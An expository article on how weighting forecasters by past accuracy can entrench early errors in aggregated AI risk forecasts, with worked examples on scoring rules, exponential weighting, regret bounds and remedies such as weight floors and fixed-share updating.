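# How Weighting Forecasters by Track Record Can Entrench Early Errors in AI Risk Assessment

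## What track-record weighting is and where AI forecasts use it

A published forecast about the risks of AI is often an aggregate, a single number that combines the probabilities several people or AI systems gave for an event. Track-record weighting gives more weight to contributors with better past scores, since people who forecast well last year may well do so again. However, a contributor who did well early, through luck or because the early questions happened to suit them, might gain influence that later evidence is slow to remove.

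In an invented example, two forecasters estimate the chance that an AI-assisted cyberattack will cause more than $10 billion of damage before the end of 2030. One, who has excellent past scores, says 1%. The other, a dissenter with a middling record, says 20%. A plain average gives 10.5%. If the organiser gives the high scorer 90% of the weight, the aggregate falls to 2.9%, and if the organiser drops the dissenter, it falls to 1%. Giving the dissenter 90% of the weight instead raises it to 18.1%. A ministry that pays for new defences whenever the estimated risk exceeds 5% would pay if the organiser used the plain average or favoured the dissenter, but not if the organiser favoured the high scorer or dropped the dissenter, even though the two forecasts are the same in every case.

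### Scoring past forecasts

A question resolves once its outcome is settled, and forecasts on it can then be scored. One measure of forecasts is calibration, the agreement between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. Of a hundred events that a calibrated forecaster puts at 20%, about twenty occur. Calibration alone is a weak test, because someone who knows that a fifth of questions tend to resolve Yes can answer 20% every time and be well calibrated without distinguishing likely events from unlikely ones.

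The Brier score also rewards forecasters for distinguishing events that happen from events that don't. It is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, so lower is better. Suppose the high scorer gives the cyberattack a 1% chance and the dissenter gives it 20%. If the attack doesn't happen, the high scorer gets 0.01² = 0.0001 and the dissenter gets 0.2² = 0.04. If it does, they get 0.99² ≈ 0.98 and 0.8² = 0.64.

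The log score is the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened, and higher is better. If the attack comes, the high scorer, who said 1%, gets ln 0.01 = −4.61, and the dissenter, who said 20%, gets ln 0.2 = −1.61. If it does not, they get −0.01 and −0.22. The log score penalises a confident miss more than the Brier score does. On a series of similar questions, one attack wipes out the lead that the high scorer built up over eight or nine questions without an attack under the Brier score, and over about fourteen under the log score. Which forecaster has the better record can therefore depend on which score the organiser picked.

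Both are proper scoring rules, which means forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they believe. Someone who believes an event has a 20% chance of happening expects a Brier score of 0.16 from reporting 20%, and 0.196 from reporting 1%. According to *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski et al., 2021), meteorologists developed such rules in the 1950s to encourage truthful forecasts and to compare forecasters' accuracy.

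Forecasters' scores are hard to compare because some questions are harder than others. Peter Mühlbacher, Peter Scoblic and Will Aldred of Metaculus, an online platform where thousands of people post forecasts, give benchmarks for Brier scores. Answering 50% to every question earns 0.25, and guessing at random earns 0.33 on average. But even a perfectly calibrated forecaster will score worse than 0.207 on questions whose true probability lies between 30% and 70%. A raw score therefore mixes skill with the difficulty of the questions. Platforms deal with this by comparing people with others who forecast on the same questions, as Metaculus does with its Peer scores. This adjusts for difficulty, but not for whether the questions resemble the one that a policymaker now wants answered.

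### From equal weights to deference

Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues (2022) distinguish one-size-fits-all ways of combining forecasts, such as simple averaging, from customised ones, such as weighted averaging, that need data on past performance. Equal weighting is a one-size-fits-all method in which each forecast counts the same and the organiser takes the mean or the median. Some organisers who weight equally take the geometric mean of the odds instead of averaging the probabilities. In the cyberattack example, the odds are 1 to 99 and 1 to 4, and their geometric mean is about 1 to 20, so the aggregate is 4.8%, just under the ministry's threshold.

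Continuous weighting counts every forecaster but gives more weight to those with better scores. The best-documented case for AI questions is the Metaculus Prediction, an aggregate that Metaculus built on an internal reputation score for each user. *Wisdom of the crowd vs the best of the best*, a post by a Metaculus employee, explains the method. A newcomer starts with a reputation of −0.5, slightly below the average of zero. Each time a question resolves, the platform updates the user's reputation according to how many points they earned relative to others. The algorithm then combines the forecasts, giving more weight to users with better past performance, and extremises the result, pushing it towards 0 or 1. Reputation reflects timing as well as accuracy. Under the points system of the time, people who forecast late in the life of a question usually earned fewer points, so a late arrival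 could lose reputation even with a good forecast.

Selection is the extreme case of track-record weighting. The organiser uses only the forecasters with the best past scores, which amounts to giving them a weight of 1 and everyone else a weight of 0. This needs no formula and is easy to explain to a client, but it discards whatever the excluded forecasters knew.

Informal deference needs no organiser. A reader sees a leaderboard, or the word "superforecaster" on a report, and trusts that forecast over others. Nobody records these weights, so nobody can check them. This deference can also continue after the forecasting ends. RAND, the American research organisation, has closed its forecasting programme, but its read-only archive still has leaderboards that rank forecasters by Brier score relative to others. Readers deciding whom to believe about a new technology question can still look up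 who did well on the last 298 questions.

### Who does what for AI

Metaculus deprecated the Metaculus Prediction in November 2024, and users can now find it only in the Aggregation Explorer. By the platform's own count, the weighted aggregate was only slightly more accurate than the Community Prediction, with a Brier score of 0.107 against 0.108 on questions that resolved in 2021. The Community Prediction, now the platform's main number, is a median that gives recent forecasts more weight and takes no account of who made them. Metaculus still uses past scores in hiring. It pays a team of Pro Forecasters to work on questions for clients, and it recruits them mainly from the community members with the best track records. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a synthesis of Metaculus analyses, describes a ranking of AI models that uses both the Pros and the Community Prediction as human baselines, so one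 of the two baselines comes from forecasters selected largely for their track records.

The programme that RAND closed had begun elsewhere. Under its earlier name, INFER, it produced forecasts on technology and geopolitics for US government policymakers. INFER's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2022) describes the crowd forecast as a plain mean "initially", with a plan to give more weight over time to people with the best records. RAND's *Frequently Asked Questions*, written after the programme changed hands, still describes that plan in the future tense. The selection of forecasters also gave track record some influence here. RAND paid a group of pro forecasters to answer a high volume of questions, and its *Hear from Pro Forecasters* describes them as combining experience in the subject with top-ranked accuracy. A plain mean gives a professional no more weight than an amateur on any one question,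 but someone who answers nearly every question influences more of the programme's forecasts.

Superforecasters are the best-known group of forecasters selected by track record. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) uses the term for people who either reached the top 2% for accuracy in a given year of a forecasting tournament funded by a US intelligence research agency, or did very well on Good Judgment Open, a public site for geopolitical forecasting. In a panel made up only of superforecasters, past scores determine who gets in, and the members' forecasts can then be combined with a plain median.

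The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies forecasting methods, surveys the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) every month about AI capabilities, adoption and effects. The panel has 339 domain experts, including highly cited computer scientists, economists, technical staff at AI companies and policy specialists. The institute chose them for their knowledge and standing, not for their past scores. The panel also includes members of the public and 60 superforecasters, according to the institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* discusses a fifth wave of results from February 2026.

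LEAP's organisers do not weight individuals by record. They report a median for each group, or a mean where the probabilities must add up to 100%. Superforecasters and experts mostly agree, and where they differ the experts tend to expect more progress. The organisers let readers decide which group to defer to. (The institute's earlier Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament also reported superforecasters and experts separately.) Murphy and colleagues use past accuracy once, as a check. They split the public participants by whether they had forecast well or badly in other studies, and found that neither group systematically expected more progress. In that sample at least, weighting by record would not have pushed the aggregate consistently towards faster or slower AI progress.

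Quantitative risk models differ because hardly any outcomes exist to score experts on. Historical data on harm from advanced AI are scarce, so modellers ask experts for the missing numbers. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, list the precautions that good practice requires: a formal protocol, training in calibration, and a diverse panel whose individual biases average out. Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, ask assessors to place likelihood and severity in coarse, order-of-magnitude bands rather than give precise probabilities. Such answers would be awkward to score even if the outcomes became known.

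The fullest worked example comes from SaferAI, a non-profit that builds models of AI-assisted cyberattacks. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) break an attack into steps and ask experts how far an AI model of a given ability would change each one. Following the IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate), the experts estimate alone, discuss the results as a group, and revise their estimates. The modellers then run thousands of simulated draws using the revised estimates. Each draw picks one expert at random, with equal probability, and uses that expert's numbers throughout. With ten experts, a lone dissenter would supply about a tenth of the draws, so the dissent would show up in the spread of the final distribution, whereas a median would hide it. When the team replaces the human experts with a language model playing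 five cybersecurity specialists, it takes a simple mean of the estimates.

Some other users of structured elicitation test experts on questions with known answers and weight them by the results. Murray and colleagues give their experts calibration exercises but do not weight the experts. Superforecasters take part only by questioning the experts' reasoning during the discussion. This could still affect the estimates, since an expert may concede points to a skilled questioner, but that influence is not part of any formula.

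Of these programmes, only Metaculus is known to have published an aggregate that weighted individuals by past scores, and it has retired that aggregate. Formal weights are nearly absent from AI risk assessment, so track records matter mainly through organisers' selection of forecasters and any deference readers give them. A forecaster with a low continuous weight keeps forecasting and can regain weight, but one who was never invited produces no new scores that might show the exclusion was a mistake.

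### The hypothesis and its rival

Entrenchment means that an early error keeps influencing the aggregate forecast after evidence against it exists or could have been gathered. Track-record weighting causes entrenchment only if a series of events occurs, each leading to the next, and each of these steps can be tested.

1. Early scores partly reflect luck, or a set of questions unlike the ones that matter. The AI questions on Metaculus range from hardware to legislation to the popularity of research fields, and Metaculus staff caution that a good record across them "doesn't guarantee that predictions on any specific AI question will be accurate".
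2. Weights follow those scores, whether a formula sets them, an organiser does so by choosing a panel, or a reader does so by deferring.
3. Influence concentrates. A common measure is the effective number of sources, one divided by the sum of the squared weights. With weights of 0.9 and 0.1 it is about 1.2, even though two people answered.
4. Dissenters move towards the favoured view to protect their own standing, or stop taking part.
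5. Feedback comes too slowly to correct the weights before someone relies on the aggregate.

Some links in the chain matter more than others. Muted dissent makes an error harder to notice, but the aggregate can stay wrong even if dissenters keep speaking at a tenth of the weight. Fast feedback would break the chain even if every earlier link held. The high scorer's 1% in the cyberattack example may also be correct, in which case weighting gave the ministry a better estimate than an unweighted average would have.

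Supporters of track-record weighting argue that equal weighting gives a permanent share of the result to people who guess, misread the question, or say 20% to everything, and that weighting by track record filters them out. *Forecasting forecaster accuracy* describes how the Good Judgment Project, the research team that first identified superforecasters, gave more weight to its most skilled members in its aggregates while keeping the benefits of a crowd. In the tournament data behind *Crowd Prediction Systems* (2016), small elite crowds outperformed larger ones. Murphy and colleagues also cite earlier work in which superforecasters stayed accurate over several years, which should not happen if their first good scores had been luck.

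On this view, the weights also correct themselves, because a favoured forecaster who makes bad forecasts gets a bad score and loses influence without anyone having to win an argument. Designers can also deal with some early distortions directly. For example, Metaculus hides the Community Prediction when a question first opens so that the first few forecasts do not anchor the rest.

However, track-record weighting can correct itself only once questions resolve. The Good Judgment Project's questions resolved within weeks or months. LEAP includes a question about what share of the revenue from newly approved drugs in 2040 will come from drugs discovered with AI. A forecaster who is badly wrong about that could keep an excellent record on other questions for more than a decade before the answer counts against them.

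## The mathematics of how weights concentrate and recover

How long a badly wrong forecaster keeps their influence depends on the rule that turns scores into weights. Exponential weighting is a standard rule with a well-developed theory, and an organiser can run it in five steps.

1. Give each of the N forecasters the same starting weight, 1/N.
2. Publish the weighted mean of their forecasts on the next question.
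3. When the question resolves, work out each forecaster's loss. This can be the Brier score, or the log score with its sign flipped so that lower is better.
4. Multiply each weight by exp(−η × loss). The learning rate η (eta) is a positive number that the organiser chooses.
5. Divide all the weights by their sum, so that they add up to 1 again, and go back to step 2.

Losses add up in the exponent, so after any number of questions each weight is proportional to exp(−η × total loss). Pfitzner, Wintenberger and colleagues (2025), in *Contribution of Expert Aggregation to Temperature Prediction Part I*, use this rule and several related ones to combine French weather forecasts. They explain that an η close to zero gives equal weighting, while a very large η gives all the weight to whoever has the lowest total loss so far, which amounts to selecting that forecaster.

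With the log score and η = 1, the rule is Bayesian updating. The loss is −ln p, where p is the probability the forecaster gave to what happened, so step 4 multiplies the weight by p. If A gave 60% to what happened and B gave 30%, the odds on A double. Someone who believed that exactly one forecaster had the right probabilities for every question would get the same weights by using Bayes' theorem to work out which one. Freund, Schapire and colleagues point out in *Using and combining predictors that specialize* that the method doesn't need this belief, and they treat the weights as plain numbers. The belief still helps to explain why the weights concentrate. Evidence accumulates in favour of one forecaster, and the rule makes no allowance for A being better on elections and B on AI.

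### What the guarantee covers

The mathematical case for exponential weighting rests on a bound on regret, which is the aggregate's total loss minus that of the best single forecaster in hindsight. If every loss lies between 0 and 1, and the organiser knows the number of questions T in advance and sets η to sqrt(8 ln N / T), regret is at most sqrt(T ln N / 2), or sqrt(ln N / (2T)) per question.

With 100 forecasters, the bound is about 0.25 per question after 38 questions and 0.03 after 2,000. It is useful after 2,000 questions but nearly worthless after 38, since anyone can get a Brier score of 0.25 by always answering 50%. An organiser who does not know T in advance can lower η as questions accumulate, and *From Many Models, One* (Ballarin, Grigoryeva and Li, 2025) quotes a bound about 41% larger for that case.

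The log score allows a much stronger bound. Total regret is at most ln N, however many questions there are, as Adamskiy, Koolen and colleagues (2016) note. Under Bayesian updating, the probability the aggregate gives to the whole sequence of outcomes is the plain average of the probabilities the N forecasters gave it. That average is at least 1/N of the best forecaster's probability, and taking logarithms gives the bound. For 100 forecasters, the bound is 4.6 log units, or about 0.002 per question after 2,000 questions.

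Both bounds hold for any sequence of outcomes, even one that an adversary picked to make the aggregate look bad, so they don't depend on early scores reflecting skill. This is a serious argument for weighting by track record, and equal weighting has no comparable guarantee against the best member of the panel. But the bounds apply only to the total loss over all questions, not to how that loss is distributed among them.

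### A lead of 22,000 to 1

Suppose A and B start with equal weights, and the organiser uses the log score with η = 1. A beats B by 0.05 log units on each of 200 geopolitical questions, a small edge equivalent to A giving 63% to the actual outcome when B gives 60%. Over 200 questions this adds up to 10 log units, so A's weight becomes e¹⁰, or about 22,000, times B's, and B's share of the total weight falls to 0.0045%.

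Then questions about AI begin to resolve, and B is far better at them, giving three times A's probability to each outcome that occurs (say 30% against 10%). Each outcome divides the odds on A by three. After nine outcomes the odds have been divided by 19,683 and A is just ahead, and the tenth puts B in front. At two outcomes a year, A stays ahead for five years. If the organiser never lets B's weight fall below 1%, A's lead cannot exceed 99 to 1, and B overtakes A after five outcomes, or two and a half years.

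A slower learning rate makes the aggregate far less lopsided while B catches up, but it doesn't shorten the wait. With η = 0.1, A's lead after the geopolitical questions is only e¹, about 2.7 to 1, so B keeps 27% of the weight. But each AI outcome also moves the weights less. B still needs ten of them to overtake A, because the forecaster with the lower total loss always has the higher weight.

The estimate of ten questions could be far too low, because B is unlikely to gain on every question. Suppose B says 30%, A says 10%, and the events happen 30% of the time. A then gains a little whenever an event fails to happen, and B's average gain per question drops from 1.1 log units to about 0.15. B would need around 65 questions to overtake A, which would take more than thirty years at two questions a year. But if A had said 1% and B 20% each time, as in the cyberattack example, four attacks would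 have been enough.

The guarantee holds throughout. After nine AI outcomes, the aggregate's total loss over all 209 questions is within 0.06 log units of A's, and A is still the best forecaster overall. On the nine AI questions alone, however, the aggregate's loss is 9.2 log units higher than B's, or about one log unit per question. An organiser could truthfully report that the aggregate was nearly as good as the best forecaster on the panel, even though a ministry that used it only for AI would have been badly served.

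### From weights to a single number

The effective number of sources measures how concentrated the weights are. The table shows it for several sets of weights, along with the aggregate when A puts the chance of the cyberattack at 1% and B at 20%. The last column averages the log-odds instead of the probabilities, which is the same as taking the geometric mean of the odds.

| Odds on A against B | Effective number of sources | Weighted mean of probabilities | Weighted mean of log-odds |
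|---|---|---|---|
| 22,000 to 1 | 1.0001 | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 99 to 1 | 1.02 | 1.2% | 1.0% |
| 2.7 to 1 | 1.65 | 6.1% | 2.3% |
| 1 to 1 | 2 | 10.5% | 4.8% |

The 1% floor halved B's recovery time, so it helps a dissenter regain influence later, but it barely changes the current aggregate. At 99 to 1, the aggregate is 1.2%, still below the ministry's 5% threshold for action. The table also shows that the pooling method can matter as much as the weights. At 2.7 to 1, as with equal weights, the aggregate is above the ministry's threshold if the organiser averages probabilities and below it if the organiser averages log-odds.

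Equal weighting does not by itself keep dissent visible, because a median can hide a minority's forecasts. Suppose four forecasters say 1% and three say 20%. The median is 1%, the mean is 9.1%, and averaging the log-odds gives 3.8%. If the three dissenters raised their forecasts to 90%, the median would still be 1%. Weight floors don't fix this, since small weights on the far side of a weighted median don't move it. The same insensitivity protects the aggregate from people who misread the question or answer carelessly. *Forecast combinations* (Wang, Hyndman and colleagues, 2022), a review of fifty years of research, finds little agreement on whether the mean or the median does better.

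Any average of forecasts loses information when the forecasters know different things. *Combining Information from Multiple Forecasters* (Satopää, 2017) gives the example of two doctors who each put a patient's chance of being healthy at 90%, one from a scan and the other from a blood test. Someone who had seen both results would be more confident, but any mean or median of the two forecasts is still 90%. *Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts* (Satopää and Ungar, 2015) proves more generally that a weighted average that gives weight to at least two different calibrated forecasts is always under-confident, meaning that it stays too close to the base rate (how often such events happen overall). Giving one forecaster all the weight avoids the problem only if that person already knows everything the others know.

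The usual correction is to extremise, but Satopää and Ungar show that pushing every forecast towards 0 or 1 can move some in the wrong direction. If it rains on 20% of days and the average forecast for tomorrow is 30%, the forecast should be adjusted up, away from the base rate, even though 30% is nearer to 0 than to 1. Nobody knows the base rate for the cyberattack. If it is 1%, an aggregate of 4.8% should probably be higher, and if it is 10%, lower. For a rare but growing risk, the extremising in the Metaculus Prediction could have moved the forecast in the wrong direction.

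The effective number of sources depends only on the weights, so it can also make an equally weighted panel look more varied than it is. Kahn (2012), in *A Generative Bayesian Model for Aggregating Experts' Probabilities*, considers a panel whose members are equally accurate and whose forecasts all have the same pairwise correlation, ρ, given the outcome. By Kahn's measure, N forecasters together are N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ) times as accurate as one. With a correlation of 0.5, ten forecasters are 1.8 times as accurate as one, and a hundred are just under 2 times as accurate. Taking weight away from one of a hundred like-minded people barely reduces accuracy, but taking it away from the only person with different information could reduce it a lot, even if that person's record is mediocre.

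Some of the temperature forecasts that Pfitzner and colleagues combined were deliberately low or high, and these did badly on average. But during ten days one December in the Alpine town of Chamonix, only two of the low forecasts stayed close to the real temperature, and all the others were too warm. A weighted average always falls within the range of the forecasts it combines, so without those two, no choice of weights could have produced a good forecast.

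### Why equal weights are hard to beat

If dissenters with poor records can be worth keeping, how much weight should they get? Bates and Granger answered this for two forecasters in 1969. Call the variances of the forecasters' errors a² and b², and the covariance between them c. If A gets weight w and B gets 1 − w, the variance of the combined error is w²a² + (1 − w)²b² + 2w(1 − w)c. Assuming that neither forecaster is biased, it is smallest when

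w = (b² − c) / (a² + b² − 2c).

Suppose B's typical error is 20% larger than A's, so that a = 1 and b = 1.2. A should get 59% of the weight if their errors are independent, 68% if the errors have a correlation of 0.5, and 92% if the correlation is 0.8. At 0.9 the formula gives A 129% and B minus 29%, because B's errors are now mostly exaggerated copies of A's, and subtracting some of B's forecast helps cancel them. The gap in skill is the same in all four cases. An organiser who can't tell whether the correlation is 0.8 or 0.9 doesn't know whether B should get a small weight or a negative one.

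This sensitivity helps to explain what economists call the forecast combination puzzle. Weights based on past errors often do worse than equal weights, although in theory they should do at least as well. Wang and colleagues document this across decades of studies. In the example with independent errors, the best possible weights give an error variance of 0.590 and equal weights give 0.610, so knowing the best weights exactly reduces the variance by about 3%. An organiser who misses the right weight by 0.2 in either direction ends up with a variance of 0.688. By the ordinary formula for the error in a regression estimate, it takes about thirty past questions for estimated weights to match equal weights, and with more forecasters there are more weights to get wrong.

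According to *Model Averaging and its Use in Economics* (2017), Smith and Wallis showed that a simple average of forecasts can beat a weighted one when the best weights are close to equal, because estimating the weights adds noise. *On the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2015) notes that the estimated weights can be further from the optimum than equal weights are. It also describes a cause that seems more relevant to AI. When the process behind the outcomes changes, weights that suited the old process may do worse than a simple average.

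*Solving the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2023) argues instead that the choice of weights adds almost nothing to the noise in standard comparisons, and that errors in the underlying forecasting models can mask even large differences between sets of weights. If so, some of the puzzle comes from tests that can't distinguish good weights from equal ones, and a tie is only weak evidence that the weights don't matter. On either view, the organiser of an AI panel with few resolved questions has little reason to trust finely tuned weights. *A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool* (2024), on probability forecasts, calls the assumption that all forecasters are equally good "arguably a plausible default" under this sort of uncertainty.

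The puzzle is not evidence against every use of past scores. Bates and Granger also proposed a simpler rule that ignores correlations and weights forecasters in inverse proportion to their past squared error, and Wang and colleagues report that such rules have outperformed attempts to allow for correlation. In the running example, this rule gives A 59% and B 41%. If B's typical error stays 20% larger than A's, the weights are the same after 2,000 questions as after 20, because they depend on the ratio of the errors. Exponential weights with a fixed η depend on the difference in total loss, so a small steady edge eventually drives the other forecaster's weight towards zero. An organiser can therefore weight forecasters by track record without concentrating influence in one source.

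Concentrating weight can also improve accuracy. When Pfitzner and colleagues used over three years of daily temperatures to set the weights, exponential weighting had a typical error of 1.27°C, compared with 1.41°C for equal weighting.

### Remedies and what they cost

The simplest remedy is to shrink the weights towards equality. An organiser who moves them halfway gives B about 25% of the weight even after A's lead has reached 22,000 to 1, and the cyberattack aggregate becomes 5.8%. If A is the better forecaster, this loses about 0.012 log units on each geopolitical question, a quarter of A's edge over B. Shrinking also doesn't change the records themselves, so B still needs ten AI outcomes to overtake A. Some versions lose part of the benefit. Wang and colleagues describe a two-step method by Diebold and Shin that first cuts some forecasters' weights to zero and then pulls the remaining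 weights towards equality, which doesn't help a dissenter removed in the first step.

A weight floor sacrifices much less accuracy in this example. Keeping B at 1% lowers the aggregate's log score by about 0.0005 log units per geopolitical question, but reduces its shortfall against B over the first ten AI outcomes from 9.7 log units to 4.6. The loss per question would be larger if B were a bad forecaster, but it could never exceed 0.01. A floor also lets forecasters recover after giving 0% to an event that happens. Without one, their weight would be multiplied by zero, and no later success could raise it.

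The floor has to suit the size of the panel. With a hundred forecasters, a floor of 1% each gives everyone equal weight. A floor of 0.1% leaves up to 90.1% for the leader and guarantees the other 99 at least 9.9% between them, however inaccurate they are. Nuthanakaluva and Gaddam (2026), in *Generalized Gibbs Ensemble Weighting for Forecast Combination*, use a floor of 0.01% when they combine 41 forecasting systems from a competition. In the two-person example, a floor that low would shorten B's recovery by only one outcome out of ten.

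Herbster and Warmuth (1998), in *Tracking the Best Expert*, designed a rule for cases in which the best forecaster changes. *Switching between Hidden Markov Models using Fixed Share* (2010) describes the standard such a rule has to meet, which is the total loss from splitting the questions into segments and using the best forecaster in each, chosen with hindsight. This is a much better benchmark for the example than the best single forecaster, because it would use A for the geopolitical questions and B for the AI ones.

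Under Herbster and Warmuth's fixed-share rule, the organiser first updates the weights in the usual way. Each forecaster then gives up a fixed fraction of their weight, which the others divide equally. If the fraction is 1%, A gains so little on each geopolitical question that the transfers nearly offset the gain, and B's weight settles at about 17%. B then overtakes A after only two AI outcomes, or one year. Before that, the aggregate loses about 0.008 log units per geopolitical question, roughly sixteen times as much as it loses with the 1% floor.

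The right fraction depends on how often the best forecaster changes. According to *Universal Codes from Switching Strategies* (2013), a fraction of zero gives plain Bayesian updating, and the natural benchmark is the true frequency of switches. Here that is one switch in about 210 questions, or 0.5%, but nobody would know this beforehand. For losses of at most 1 per question, Herbster and Warmuth bound the extra loss by a multiple of k log n + k log(L/k), where n is the number of forecasters, k the number of switches, and L the loss of the best sequence of forecasters with that many switches. The bound does not depend directly on the number of questions. *Adaptive and Efficient Algorithms for Tracking the Best Expert* (2019) describes a weight floor as closely related to fixed share, with similar guarantees when the organiser sets the floor well.

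Discounting old scores also limits a lead. If the organiser shrinks every past score by 2% each time a question resolves, A's lead levels off near 2.5 log units, or 12 to 1, and B overtakes after three AI outcomes. The record then depends mainly on the last fifty or so questions, so luck counts for more. Wang and colleagues warn that discounting makes the weights noisier and works poorly when nothing has really changed. Météo-France, the French weather service, has for several years used a 60-day window for its temperature forecasts. A window that short holds plenty of data on daily temperatures, but it would usually be empty for AI questions that resolve twice a year.

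The recovery times so far assume that geopolitical questions stop once the AI questions begin, but that is unlikely on a real platform. If a hundred geopolitical questions resolve each year, A gains 5 log units a year from them, while B gains 2.2 from two AI outcomes. Under plain exponential weighting, B falls further behind every year even though B is far better on AI questions.

An organiser can deal with this directly by keeping a separate record for each subject. Freund and colleagues give the mathematics for "specialists", forecasters who answer only some of the questions. Specialists who don't forecast on a question keep the same weight, and the update redistributes only the combined weight of those who do. An organiser can enter A-on-geopolitics and A-on-AI as separate specialists, and do the same for B. A and B then have equal weights on the first AI question, and after one outcome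 B leads by three to one.

The drawback is that the AI record starts empty. Ten questions are too few to judge anyone well, and the organiser has discarded 200 questions that may reflect general forecasting skill. Somebody also has to decide whether a question about chip exports belongs to AI or geopolitics, and could decide after seeing which forecasters would benefit. A compromise is to carry over part of the old lead. If A starts the AI record with a tenth of it, 1 log unit, the odds are 2.7 to 1 in A's favour, and a single outcome can reverse them.

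None of these rules works without outcomes, and outcomes may take years. Organisers can use weighting methods that allow for this delay. *Online Learning with Optimism and Delay* (2021) develops such methods and applies them to weather forecasts two to six weeks ahead, and *SubseasonalClimateUSA* (2021) uses one of them with the delay set to two or three forecasting rounds. Joulani, György and Szepesvári (2013), in *Online Learning under Delayed Feedback*, show that delay adds to the regret bound when outcomes come from a stable random process, by an amount that depends on how many questions are outstanding at once, but multiplies the bound when outcomes can follow any pattern. In the second case, with 100 forecasters and 2,000 questions, of which up to 99 are unresolved at any time, the bound rises from 0.03 to 0.34 per question, the same as for 20 questions with immediate answers.

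Their method for the second case runs several copies of the weighting rule side by side. Each copy handles one question and takes another only after the first resolves. If no copy is free when a new question arrives, the organiser starts another, which under exponential weighting begins with equal weights. On a panel whose questions all resolve in 2040, every copy would still be on its first question in 2039, so every aggregate published by then would be a plain mean.

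## What a track record can reveal about rare events

An organiser who asks whether an AI-assisted cyberattack will cause $10 billion of damage by 2040 may have to wait until then to score the forecasters. To score them every year, the organiser can ask the same question about each year and add questions about other kinds of disaster. But if these events are rare, nearly all the answers will be No, and a long run of Noes reveals little about which forecasters understand the risk.

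### Telling 3% from 1%

Suppose every event in the series truly has a 3% chance of happening, and one forecaster always says 3% while another always says 1%. For a $10 billion attack, their forecasts imply expected losses of $300 million and $100 million a year, so a ministry would want to know whom to believe. But their expected Brier scores differ by only 0.0004 per question, the square of the second forecaster's error of 0.02.

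With the log score, the accurate forecaster gains ln 3 ≈ 1.10 log units on the low forecaster each time an event happens and loses ln(0.99/0.97) ≈ 0.02 each time one doesn't. The average gain is 0.03 × 1.0986 − 0.97 × 0.0204 ≈ 0.013 log units per question. This average is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are. Under the Bayesian rule, odds of 20 to 1 in the accurate forecaster's favour require a lead of ln 20, or 3.0 log units. The expected lead reaches 3.0 after about 230 independent questions, which would take an organiser about 23 years at ten unrelated risks a year.

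Long before then, the record can favour the wrong forecaster. The chance that 20 questions pass without a single event is 0.97²⁰, or 54%, and in that case the forecaster whose estimates are too low leads. The lead is only 1.5 to 1 in odds, and one event at any time in the first fifty or so questions would reverse it, so continuous weighting would do little damage here. Keeping only the top scorer would do more, because it would drop the accurate forecaster over an almost meaningless difference.

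Even 230 questions may not be enough, because that figure is for the expected lead, and the low forecaster still has an 18% chance of being ahead at that point. *Who has the best probabilities?* (MacKay, 2025) gives a formula for how much the gap between two forecasters' average Brier scores varies by luck. Here the expected gap reaches two standard deviations only after about 1,160 questions. By contrast, on questions with an even chance of Yes or No, a forecaster who is always ten percentage points off has about a 2% chance of beating one who always says 50% over 400 questions. MacKay won a university department's forecasting tournament for the 2010 World Cup by an average of 0.002 over 64 matches, when a convincing margin would have been about 0.02, and later judged that the lead probably came from luck.

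Past scores are better at catching forecasters whose estimates are too high than those whose estimates are too low. If the truth is 3%, the expected odds against someone who always says 9% reach 20 to 1 after about 103 questions. Someone who always says 1% is also wrong by a factor of three, but reaching the same odds takes more than twice as many questions. For someone who always says 20%, it takes only 23. Supporters of track-record weighting can fairly say it would soon remove a habitual alarmist from the panel, but it would take much longer to remove someone who was habitually complacent.

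The choice of score makes some difference. *The problem with the Brier score* argues that the Brier score can rate a forecast of zero above a reasonable estimate of a very small probability. If the true probability is 3%, someone who says 0% has a better expected Brier score than someone who says 7%, because the expected score depends on the absolute distance from the truth. The log score would give the forecaster who said 0% minus infinity as soon as an event happened. However, 20 questions that all resolve No provide little evidence under either score.

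Most track records also mix rare events with events that are closer to even odds, and the latter dominate the average score. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, imagine a test with 50 questions about events that have a 5% chance and 50 about coin tosses. A forecaster who predicts every rare event perfectly but knows nothing about the coin tosses gets an average Brier score of 0.125 (lower is better). One who knows only the base rate of the rare events, but cuts the average score on the coin tosses from 0.25 to 0.15, gets about 0.10. The second forecaster would rank higher on a leaderboard, even though a ministry worried about rare disasters would want the first.

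Organisers can check in advance whether a set of questions could separate the forecasts they care about. *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules* (2021) recommends this check for seismology, where events are rarer still. One of its simulations gives each event a probability of 0.1% and tests how often different scores distinguish between two forecasts, using between 2,000 and 20,000 forecast bins. The 54% figure above is the same kind of check. It can be calculated before any question resolves, and it shows that 20 such questions are too few to rank forecasters.

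### Questions that share a cause

These figures assume that the questions are independent, but the outcomes of AI questions often share causes. A flaw in one widely used model could lead to several kinds of attack in the same year, and one jump in capability could settle a dozen benchmark questions.

Suppose that in nine years out of ten AI gives attackers little help, and each event has a 1% chance. In the tenth, attackers get a much more capable model, and each event has a 21% chance. The average is still 3%, so that is still the right forecast for someone who can't tell which kind of year is coming. But the chance that 20 questions about the same year all resolve No is 74%, compared with 54% if the questions were independent. After 230 questions about a single year, the low forecaster has an 83% chance of being ahead, compared with 18% for independent questions.

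Adding more questions about the same year makes this worse, because in most years 1% is exactly right. The correlation between any two outcomes in this example is about 0.12. By the formula that the previous section used for like-minded forecasters, questions about one year are worth at most about eight independent ones, however many the organiser asks. The organiser needs results from more years, including some bad ones.

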